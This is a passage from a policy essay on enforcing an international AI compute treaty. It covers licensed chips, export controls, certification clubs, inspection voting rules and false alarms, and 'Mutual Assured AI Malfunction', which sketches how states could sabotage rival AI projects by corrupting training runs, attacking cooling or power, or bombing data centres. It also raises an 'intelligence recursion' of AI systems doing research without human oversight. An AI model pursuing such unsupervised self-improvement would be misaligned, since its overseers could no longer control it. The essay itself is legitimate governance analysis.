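Governments would not decide independently, so who holds the keys matters as much as how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose the United States and an ally hold two keys, China and a partner hold two, and Switzerland holds the fifth. If a licence needed three of the five signatures, Switzerland would decide every dispute between the two sides. If it needed four, each side would need at least one signature from the other, so each could stop the other's chips. Four of five would work much like two of two, except that one lost key or absent official would not stop licensing. It is probably the best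 of the three arrangements for two rivals that both insist on a veto.

Unlike these rules, one that Aarne and Petrie mention would end a great power's fear of being switched off. A chip could run with a licence from any one of several major states, and would stop only if all of them refused. This would work against smugglers and terrorists whom every major state opposed, but a state with a key could license any chips it liked, including its own, so the others could not stop that state.

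A regime could reduce the fear by requiring more signatures for some activities than for others. One major state's signature might be enough to run existing models, while a large training run might need signatures from four of five. A refusal would then delay a new model without shutting down a country's hospitals or banks. This requires a guarantee processor that can distinguish training from ordinary use, which the simple meter cannot do.

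### How long a licence should last

Key-holders can refuse the next licence, but they cannot recall one they have already signed. If they discover a violation on the tenth day of a 30-day licence, the chips can run for another 20 days. On average, the delay is half the length of the licence.

In the meantime, the violator can keep computing. The table shows how much computing two clusters of H100-equivalents could do on one licence, using the same speed assumptions as the earlier breakout times.

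| Licence length | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 week | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |

With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a 90-day licence would run out before even the larger cluster reached the limit. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, licences would have to last no more than a day for the smaller cluster and less than three hours for the larger one. A guarantee processor enforcing a compute limit would avoid the delay, because it would stop the run at the limit without anyone having to refuse a licence.

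Short licences would create other problems. A public holiday or a computer failure at the key-holders' offices could stop legitimate work, and a state could use each renewal to demand concessions. Petrie notes that the secure memory of existing chips may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. A chip that could record 100 during a five-year life would need licences lasting at least 18 days each. He suggests that chips could instead request fresh authorisation whenever they start, but then someone must always be available to answer.

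Licences that count cycles do not run down while a chip is idle, so Petrie would let regulators ask for proof that an owner had used the old licences before issuing new ones.

### What works today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveys 20 mechanisms from the literature of 2022 to 2026, including familiar ones such as export controls. Ansari rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a product or functional prototype exists, and "near-term" means that only engineering remains. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built. The survey also matches the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, a multilateral treaty and self-regulation by industry.

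The hardware that a treaty would need most is the least mature. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain are largely ready. On-chip FLOP counting, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEGs and hardware off-switches still need R&D. Shared signing of training runs is speculative and has no prototype. Nobody has worked out in detail how to manage the keys, who the signatories should be, or what should happen when one of them does not respond.

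Ansari adopts an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years for them to spread. Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects that by between 2032 and 2036, chip manufacturing may be too dispersed for a few governments to impose the features on everyone. These ratings and dates are one author's reading of public sources, made without a panel of experts, and secret work may be further ahead.

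Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more hopeful about one flexHEG design. They thought engineers could probably develop and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. When Ansari's survey appeared 17 months later, nobody had publicly reported building the main designs or testing them against physical attack. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can often use access instead of technology, for example by letting inspectors into data centres.

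Legislators have so far focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. It would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

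Late in 2026 the bill had still not become law, and some lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. By then NVIDIA had announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

These measures would help Washington find smuggled chips but not switch them off. They could still make licensing easier to introduce, because both depend on chips that can prove their identity with a protected key. But the chips would report to an American company or agency, which will not reassure China about a later international version.

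### Chips already in use

Millions of frontier AI chips are already running without a licence. Petrie proposes a firmware update for them, which governments could order or make a condition of warranties and easier export approval. Owners of declared chips would have reason to comply, but someone with a hidden cluster would not install the update, so licensing cannot replace the search for undeclared chips.

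As with export denial, this gap would matter most under a low fixed ceiling, which old chips can still exceed. Firmware alone would also be a weak barrier to a government with specialised laboratories. Ansari therefore thinks the hardware should be designed to make tampering visible, as the IAEA's safeguards do, since perfect protection is impossible. Inspectors would still have to check licensed chips for signs of tampering.

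### Trusting the manufacturer

Most advanced AI chips are American designs, and other governments may suspect that the United States could build secret access into them. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Sharing the licence keys would do little to reassure these governments if one key-holder had secret access to the chip itself.

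One proposal is to make the guarantee processor's design public and have experts from different countries justify every choice in it. If that did not create enough trust, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two produced the same results. Its proponents think this might raise the security hardware's share of the total cost from 5% to 10%, which they consider bearable.

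Inspectors from several states would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99% chance of catching at least one of 5,000. These checks would give China much more insight than it has into today's chips, but they would require American companies to open their designs and factories, and would apply only to new production.

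Even if the hardware did only what it was supposed to do, the political objection would remain. The IAEA cannot remotely switch off a member's reactors, and Ansari expects many states to reject a comparable power over their computers.

### When a refusal is a mistake

A chip stops when its licence runs out, even if the cause is an official's typing error rather than a violation by the owner. A simple meter stops the chip whether it is being used for a forbidden training run or a hospital's diagnostic software. A treaty could provide for graded penalties, but this kind of meter can only let a chip run or stop it.

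Storing several licences on each chip would guard against brief interruptions, but it would also delay the effect of a deliberate refusal to issue more. Ansari also describes a design that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed instead of stopping it. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights, that would always permit small clusters and certain approved work, such as running a model already judged safe. The ruleset would be hard to build and harder to correct, because it would be difficult to force owners to accept a stricter version. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, chips could keep running it without a licence.

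A mistaken refusal would at least be easier to undo than a military strike. The key-holders could sign a new licence the same day if enough of them agreed the refusal was a mistake.

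## National control without a central enforcement agency

With licensed chips, whoever held the keys would have the power to punish violators. Governments could instead keep that power themselves. Each would police the chips on its own territory, and the others would respond, alone or in groups, if it policed them badly or broke the rules itself.

States would give up very little under this arrangement, because no government would have to obey an international official or let a foreign council vote on its laboratories. Most of the institutions needed already exist, including regulators, customs services, intelligence agencies and armed forces. A central agency would need them too, since inspectors can report a violation but cannot impose sanctions. Governments acting for themselves can also respond without waiting for a vote. However, the state judging a violation is often a competitor of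 the accused.

Proposals of this kind differ mainly in what a violator would lose. The mildest would cut off its access to markets, stricter ones would cut off its supply of chips, and the harshest would take away its data centres.

### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mildest version. Its International AI Organization (IAIO) would check whether each country's laws and regulators met a common minimum standard, and certify the countries that passed. National regulators would supervise the companies.

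A certified country might have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, companies that train large models, and every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A company would tell its regulator what data, hardware and training procedure it planned to use. Data-centre operators would have to turn away unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

The certificate would be valuable because certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter statement of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could begin.

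Sanctions often fail because each state hopes that others will bear the cost. The best idea in the IAIO proposal is that a country could earn its own certificate only by writing the trade bans into its domestic law. If Brazil lost its certificate, a German importer of Brazilian AI products would be breaking German law without any new decision by the German government. To spare Brazil, Germany would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left, others could follow, and the bans might then become voluntary or disappear.

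Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, which would save money and make the results more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, once made a similar point about elevators, saying that an inspection sign from the building's owner would be less convincing than one from an outside inspector.

### What happens to a country that fails an aviation audit

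Civil aviation has worked like this for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities and publishes the serious failings it finds, but it cannot ground an airline. Each government decides whether to let another country's aircraft in. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also assesses foreign authorities itself.

In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico changed its laws and trained more inspectors, and the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. Countries that fail can also get help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine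 and the United States trained its staff.

The penalty was limited and reversible, and Mexico knew what it had to fix. This kind of penalty suits a government whose regulators are understaffed or careless. It does much less against a government that intends to cheat, since 10,000 chips can perform more than 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, whereas Mexico took 28 months to recover its rating. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a secret state project would be outside the rules that certification enforces.

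Mexico had to accept the FAA's judgement because its airlines need the American market. A country that banned products containing American AI would lose much of the software its own companies use, so the United States would have little to fear from losing its certificate. The bans would also be hard to enforce against any country, because customs officers cannot tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of a program the way they can identify an aircraft's airline.

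### A club of chip suppliers

Chips are easier to withhold than software. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a club of the United States and its democratic allies, which together contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, and deny advanced chips and cloud computing to non-members. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, leaves open whether the club should admit non-democracies.

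A central organisation would publish standards, and members would put them into their own law. He thinks an international body trustworthy enough to regulate national AI industries directly is unachievable for now. Instead, the organisation's experts would evaluate members, members would review one another, and powerful states would scrutinise members through intelligence and diplomacy. A member that failed to meet the standards could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would rely on the same penalty.

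O'Keefe compares the club's early form to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM had no inspectors and relied on each member to police its own exporters. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, illegally sold the Soviets machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public in 1987, and Congress barred the company's products from the US market for three years. The threat of punishment had not prevented the sale, and the Soviet Union kept the machines.

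A chip club would have the same difficulty with its own members. O'Keefe expects it to work best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. He acknowledges that governments may go easy on national champions or build frontier systems themselves. Expelling the United States would also remove the designer of most of the chips that the club controls. China's effort to build an independent chip industry is another threat to the club, because losing access to the club's chips would not deter a country that can make the chips it needs.

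### American chip controls in December 2026

The United States already decides alone which countries and companies get most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China and Macau with case-by-case review. One condition, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

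BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records describe the licences as "Approved, not shipped". HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reported that buyers had asked for about four times as many chips.

BIS then tightened its rules for computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Under a rule in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies worldwide and covers later changes in a data centre's customers. Centres that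 already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Licences were already required for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates now faces a licence requirement. The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of country tiers that the government never enforced.

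The limit on rented compute equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the American limit and still break the strictest ceiling proposed for an AI treaty. The limit is meant to slow Chinese developers as a group and would have to be redesigned to enforce a ceiling on individual training runs.

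American officials make all the decisions. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule. BIS's End-user Review Committee, which includes several departments, decides which chip designers get "approved" status, a process that BIS (2026) restated in April. Some members of Congress also want a say, and the pending AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip exports to China.

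Anyone may comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. If BIS refuses a company a licence, the company can generally appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads the bureau, whose decision is final. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the law that ordinarily lets courts review agencies' decisions. A foreign government has no independent tribunal to appeal to and can only negotiate.

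Supplier control can hurt its target quickly once governments decide to use it. But the present American system is poorly suited to punishing treaty violations, because it restricts companies largely by where they are based. A penalty encourages compliance only if complying lifts it, and a Chinese company that respected every limit on training would still need permission to buy chips. An American company could ignore the limits and keep buying chips.

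Commercial and diplomatic interests also influence the supplier's decisions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that excessive controls would cut American companies off from major markets, and recommended using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". A government that trades chips for other favours may be reluctant to cut off a useful partner that breaks an AI agreement. Shared rules on when to deny and restore access to chips would help, and the other suppliers have reason to ask for such rules before they join.

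### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that makes its own chips, or already has enough, can ignore a supplier club. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would then turn to sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once led Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that a race to superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the leading state keeps control of its system. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it may let that state dominate the others. Rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which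 neither side could attack without being destroyed.

Sabotage would begin with espionage. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt a model's training so that the model performed worse than expected. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper says bombing would probably be unnecessary. It also says that building underground probably wouldn't protect states, because construction would take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and give saboteurs years to interfere.

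*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation that already exists, needing no treaty, but proposes several steps to keep it stable:

- Governments would tell one another which actions they might take at each stage, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war.
- They would improve their ability to disable projects by cyberattack and build large data centres far from cities.
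- They would stop chip smuggling, to keep large stocks out of the hands of governments or groups that threats do not deter.
- They would agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.
- They would open suspicious projects to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

MAIM could support a compute agreement. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections, which would show rivals which data centres only serve customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", and that states would break their promises without a threat of force behind them. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

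### Seeing the project and drawing the line

MAIM deters a project only if rivals can discover it in time and recognise that it has gone too far. Satellites can find a very large data centre while it is still under construction, but it is harder to learn what happens inside. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. This could begin with a software change in an existing data centre, with the same chips drawing the same power.

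Spies might notice the change, since many companies guard their internal messages poorly. But in the paper's cautious example, a recursion speeds up research tenfold. If a rival needed two months to discover it, check the evidence and act, the project would by then have made progress that would normally take 20 months.

Drawing the line is at least as difficult. Companies already use AI in AI research, and people's share of the work can shrink so gradually that governments never agree on when the research became autonomous. Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any rival finds it unacceptable, so the most anxious government effectively draws the line. If four states could sabotage a project and each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmless one, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 34%. A compute threshold would at least give them the same number to judge projects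 against.

Keeping sabotage covert also weakens deterrence. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which hides sabotage, but a government that blames a software fault will try again. The saboteur can claim responsibility to make the threat credible, but this reveals its methods and invites retaliation. Even successful sabotage may only delay a programme. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, did not end Iran's uranium enrichment.

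*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns of military escalation. If frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate part of this objection, which is why they want better cyberweapons and an agreement not to fortify data centres. The agreement might prevent bunkers, but it fits badly with their call for developers to protect finished models from terrorists and other thieves. Engineers can hardly build computer networks that keep criminals out but let a rival's intelligence service in, so better security would gradually weaken the milder threats MAIM relies on.

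### Protective Actions under the September 2025 draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes rules for similar attacks. Although the draft creates an agency, its Article XII lets any single Party use force on its own judgement. The agency's Executive Council may recommend such "Protective Actions", but a Party does not need the Council's permission.

The acting state must have "credible evidence" that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target may be a Party, a non-Party (including a state that has left the treaty) or a private group. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Permitted actions range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to destroying AI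 hardware by military force. Article XII forbids annexation, regime change and other unrelated aims.

The acting state must also publish a statement when the action starts, or as soon as security allows. In it, the state must explain the action's purpose, identify the activities and facilities under attack, and commit to stopping once stated conditions are met. MAIM has no such requirement, and its quieter forms of sabotage depend on secrecy. With a public statement, the target would know how to end the attack and be reassured that a strike on a data centre was not the start of a larger war.

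The attack must stop when the agency certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. Other Parties, including the target, promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the requirements. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed. If it was not, the Council can respond as it would to other violations, for example by calling for sanctions.

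These conditions are less strict than they look. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so evidence of a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could justify an attack even if the model would be no more capable than many already in use. The run might finish within days, so a state could call almost any violation an emergency and skip the sanctions. The review has no deadline and cannot undo the destruction of a facility. The promise not to retaliate covers only actions that meet the requirements, and the target would probably insist that the attack did not. If the United States struck a Chinese data centre, China would have to decide how to respond long before the Council voted.

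The November agreement of Scher and colleagues also lets states disrupt a project if milder pressure fails. Its nonproliferation measures are aimed mainly at states outside the coalition. The biggest difference is in who could judge an attack. The September Council could condemn one by majority vote, but the November Council has only two members, the United States and China, and either could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

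### Osirak and the law of self-defence

Article XII bases the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and reject any right to strike first. Others accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, often citing the *Caroline* affair of 1837, after which the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Very few accept preventive force against a danger that may arise later. A panel advising the UN Secretary-General concluded in 2004 that a state facing a threat that is not imminent should take its case to the Security Council.

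On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The campaign against the reactor had gone through stages much like those in MAIM. In 1979 saboteurs, widely believed to be Israeli agents, had blown up reactor parts in a French warehouse. Israel then decided to bomb the reactor before it began operating, because a later strike could have spread radioactive material. Israel called the attack self-defence against a future Iraqi nuclear bomb.

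The Security Council disagreed, and twelve days after the strike it unanimously adopted Resolution 487, condemning the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international inspections, called the attack a serious threat to the inspection system, and declared Iraq entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour, but its ambassador gave as the reason that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether a strike could ever be lawful. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation.

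The legal case for bombing a data centre would usually be weaker still. Israel could point to a hostile neighbour that had fought it in several wars, whereas a rival's training run may not be intended to threaten anyone. Supporters of Article XII could answer that a threat should count as imminent when there is one last chance to prevent it, as some lawyers already hold, and that there might be no later chance to stop a superintelligence. But this argument depends on predicting what the model will be able to do, and governments disagree about that.

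An attacker could also argue that Parties to the treaty agreed to such attacks in advance. That would help its case against another Party, but the Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Lawyers also dispute whether a state can validly consent to future attacks it knows nothing about. The argument would not work against a state that had never joined, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it.

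Osirak is also poor evidence that a strike ends a programme. The bombing delayed Iraq's route to plutonium, but Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more people and money into secret uranium enrichment. Inspectors learned the full extent of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 raised the same concern about work moving out of sight. A government that lost a large data centre to an attack could likewise hide its remaining chips across smaller sites, which its rivals would find much harder to detect.

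## Ordering inspections and judging the evidence

An inspection can resolve a suspicion about a hidden data centre without force, but only if someone has authority to order it and other governments accept what the inspectors find. Under a universal agency or an American-Chinese coalition, a council would order inspections. An international owner could enter its own buildings at any time but would need permission to search anyone else's. Under national control, each government would depend on its own intelligence and whatever access its rivals offered.

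### The votes an inspection needs

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections very hard to block. Any Party can request one anywhere on another Party's territory, and it goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it. Under Article IX, the Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) must vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours, and neither the Party that requested it nor the Party to be inspected may vote.

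Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours of the request. But after the inspectors send their first progress report, they can continue unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them. Nobody has used these rules, because the treaty is not in force. It still needs to be ratified by several states, including the United States and China.

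*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* requires a majority of the agency's 15-member Council to order an inspection, which means eight votes if absent members count toward the total. The Council can act on a Party's request or on the work of the agency's own analysts. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons cannot itself request access to a suspect site, so a member state has to ask, as the American think tank FDD noted in 2021. Article X of the November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues closely follows the September *Tentative Draft* but requires consensus instead of a majority.

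| Agreement | Votes needed for an inspection | Fewest members who can prevent it | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | none, unless 31 of 41 vote to stop it | 31 | at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, then up to 108 hours before it enters the site |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | 30 of 51 | 22 | Council decides within 96 hours; at least 24 hours' notice before arrival |
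| September 2025 AI draft | 8 of 15 | 8 | access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection |
| November 2025 AI agreement | 2 of 2 at first | 1 | access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection |

Abstentions help an inspection go ahead under the chemical rule but help block it under the nuclear and AI rules. If a third of each of the three larger councils supports an inspection, a third opposes it and a third abstains, the chemical inspection goes ahead because about 14 members object and it would take 31 to stop it. The nuclear inspection fails with 17 of the 30 votes it needs, and the AI inspection fails with five of the eight it needs.

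A rule that makes inspections easy to start also makes them easier to abuse, for example to look around a competitor's factory. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Council can consider making an abusive accuser pay part of the cost. The test-ban treaty, as published by CTBTO, the organisation preparing for its entry into force, also lets its Council suspend the accuser's rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. Article X of the two AI texts contains no such penalty and relies on the vote and on the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each Party's territory. In the September version, a majority of the Council could raise that limit, but in the November version the United States or China could veto any increase, including one for its own territory.

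### Why no state has requested a chemical challenge inspection

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not request an inspection.

A request for an inspection is a formal accusation, and making one is risky. The requesting state has to submit the information behind its concern, which may expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim that they cleared it, whether it was innocent or had cleaned the site. It can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser, and most states with a large chemical industry or secret military laboratories have places they would rather not open.

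Governments also have milder options. Article IX encourages them to ask each other for clarification first, and the state concerned must answer within ten days. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that the organisation dealt successfully with many failures to implement the treaty through informal clarification, technical assistance visits and deadlines set by the Council. In most of these cases, the government was willing to correct the failure.

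In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) recounts that the arms control specialist Paul Walker asked why Washington had not requested an inspection if it had such specific intelligence. Russia, Syria's ally, would have needed 30 other votes to block the request. But inspectors would have needed Syria's cooperation to work safely during a civil war, and a visit that found nothing would have weakened the case for the strike.

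States also become more reluctant to request a challenge inspection the longer they go without one, because a request looks more hostile with each year that passes. Masterson (2021), of the Arms Control Association, urged states to set a precedent by requesting one. An AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule and still create a right that no state dares to use.

### Inspections without an accusation

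The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided this problem with quotas. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year after that. Neither side needed a vote or had to explain its suspicions, and both used the inspections routinely. However, the quota covered only missile sites listed in the treaty, so inspectors could not use it to search an unlisted building.

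The AI texts use the same number, 20, but as a limit on inspections that the Council must still approve. If each of the two founding powers were instead entitled to 20 inspections a year, including at undeclared sites, neither would need the other's consent or have to accuse it publicly. The inspected state would lose some protection for its secrets, but the quota would limit how often that happened.

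*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts them by whether states inspected each other, the treaty created a new inspectorate, or an existing organisation supplied the inspectors. The study comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University and was done after a two-day research event there in April 2026.

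Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. An institution's inspectors carried out the inspections in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties, but in only 4.9% under bilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are more credible.

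The figures mainly show that the choice of inspectors depends on the number of members, so they are consistent with both a universal agency and a coalition of two. Even among the multilateral mechanisms, slightly more than half did not use institutional inspectors. The analysis counts how often states chose each model but does not measure which caught more violations. Its finding that all ten clauses protecting national technical means, such as satellites, come from bilateral treaties also looks doubtful, because Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the multilateral test-ban treaty.

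Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore make continuous monitoring the main layer of an AI treaty. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and inspectors would visit sites where something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The researchers argue that verification cannot depend on one state's willingness to accuse another, because governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

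### How many alarms would be false

Automatic inspections would remove the need for an accuser, but they could easily overwhelm the inspectors. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites and one of them is breaking the treaty. A test of power use and network traffic catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. The expected number of flagged sites is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 999 ≈ 51.

Fewer than 2% of those flags would be correct. At 20 inspections a year, the inspectors would need two and a half years to visit every flagged site. If the violator was among the flagged sites and the inspectors visited them in random order, they would take about 16 months on average to reach it. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish about 400 training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

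Better screening would help a great deal, as the table shows. The last row assumes two tests, each as good as the original, with an inspection only if a site fails both.

| Screening | Sites flagged | Correct flags | Time to visit all at 20 a year | Chance of missing the violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% false alarms | 51 | 2% | 2.5 years | 5% |
| One test, 0.5% false alarms | 6 | 16% | under 4 months | 5% |
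| Two independent tests, 5% false alarms each | 3 | 27% | 2 months | 10% |

The figures for two tests hold only if the tests' errors are independent. A new kind of scientific computing that resembled AI training might set off false alarms in both. Repeating a test also produces more false alarms, so monthly screening with the single 5% test would wrongly flag about 600 sites a year. Monitors would need a simpler step, such as asking for power records, before they sent a team.

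At declared data centres, inspectors could investigate many alarms without using the quota, because both AI texts provide for continuous monitoring there. Undeclared buildings are a bigger problem, because analysts who applied the 5% test to 100,000 commercial buildings would flag about 5,000. Intelligence about a particular building is therefore more useful than screening alone, but who will share it remains an open question.

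Proving that a country has no hidden data centre is harder still. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating the number of hidden chips by subtracting those at declared sites from the total supply. This estimate would miss any chips manufactured in secret.

### Access within 24 hours

Under both AI texts, a state must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The chemical convention can allow up to five days between notice and entry.

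Twenty-four hours is too little time to hide a large cluster. A site with 10,000 H100s would have about 1,250 standard eight-chip servers weighing more than 150 tonnes, and officials outside would notice the trucks needed to move them. But the staff could delete the logs and the model within minutes, or send a copy of the model elsewhere over the network, so the inspectors might find the chips without learning what they had been used for.

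This would matter less at an undeclared site, because possessing more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility would already break either agreement. Chips at a declared site are lawful, so the evidence there would have to come from monitoring equipment that had recorded their activity before the inspection.

Disagreement over the inspectors could also stall an inspection. Both the inspected Party and the Party that requested the inspection must approve the team, and the operator keeps lists of approved inspectors so they can do this in advance. Under the chemical convention, a state can reject names on the general list but cannot remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of the inspection. The AI texts lack that rule, so the inspected Party could withdraw its approval at the last moment. They also do not specify who approves the team in place of the requesting Party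 when the operator's own analysts prompted the inspection.

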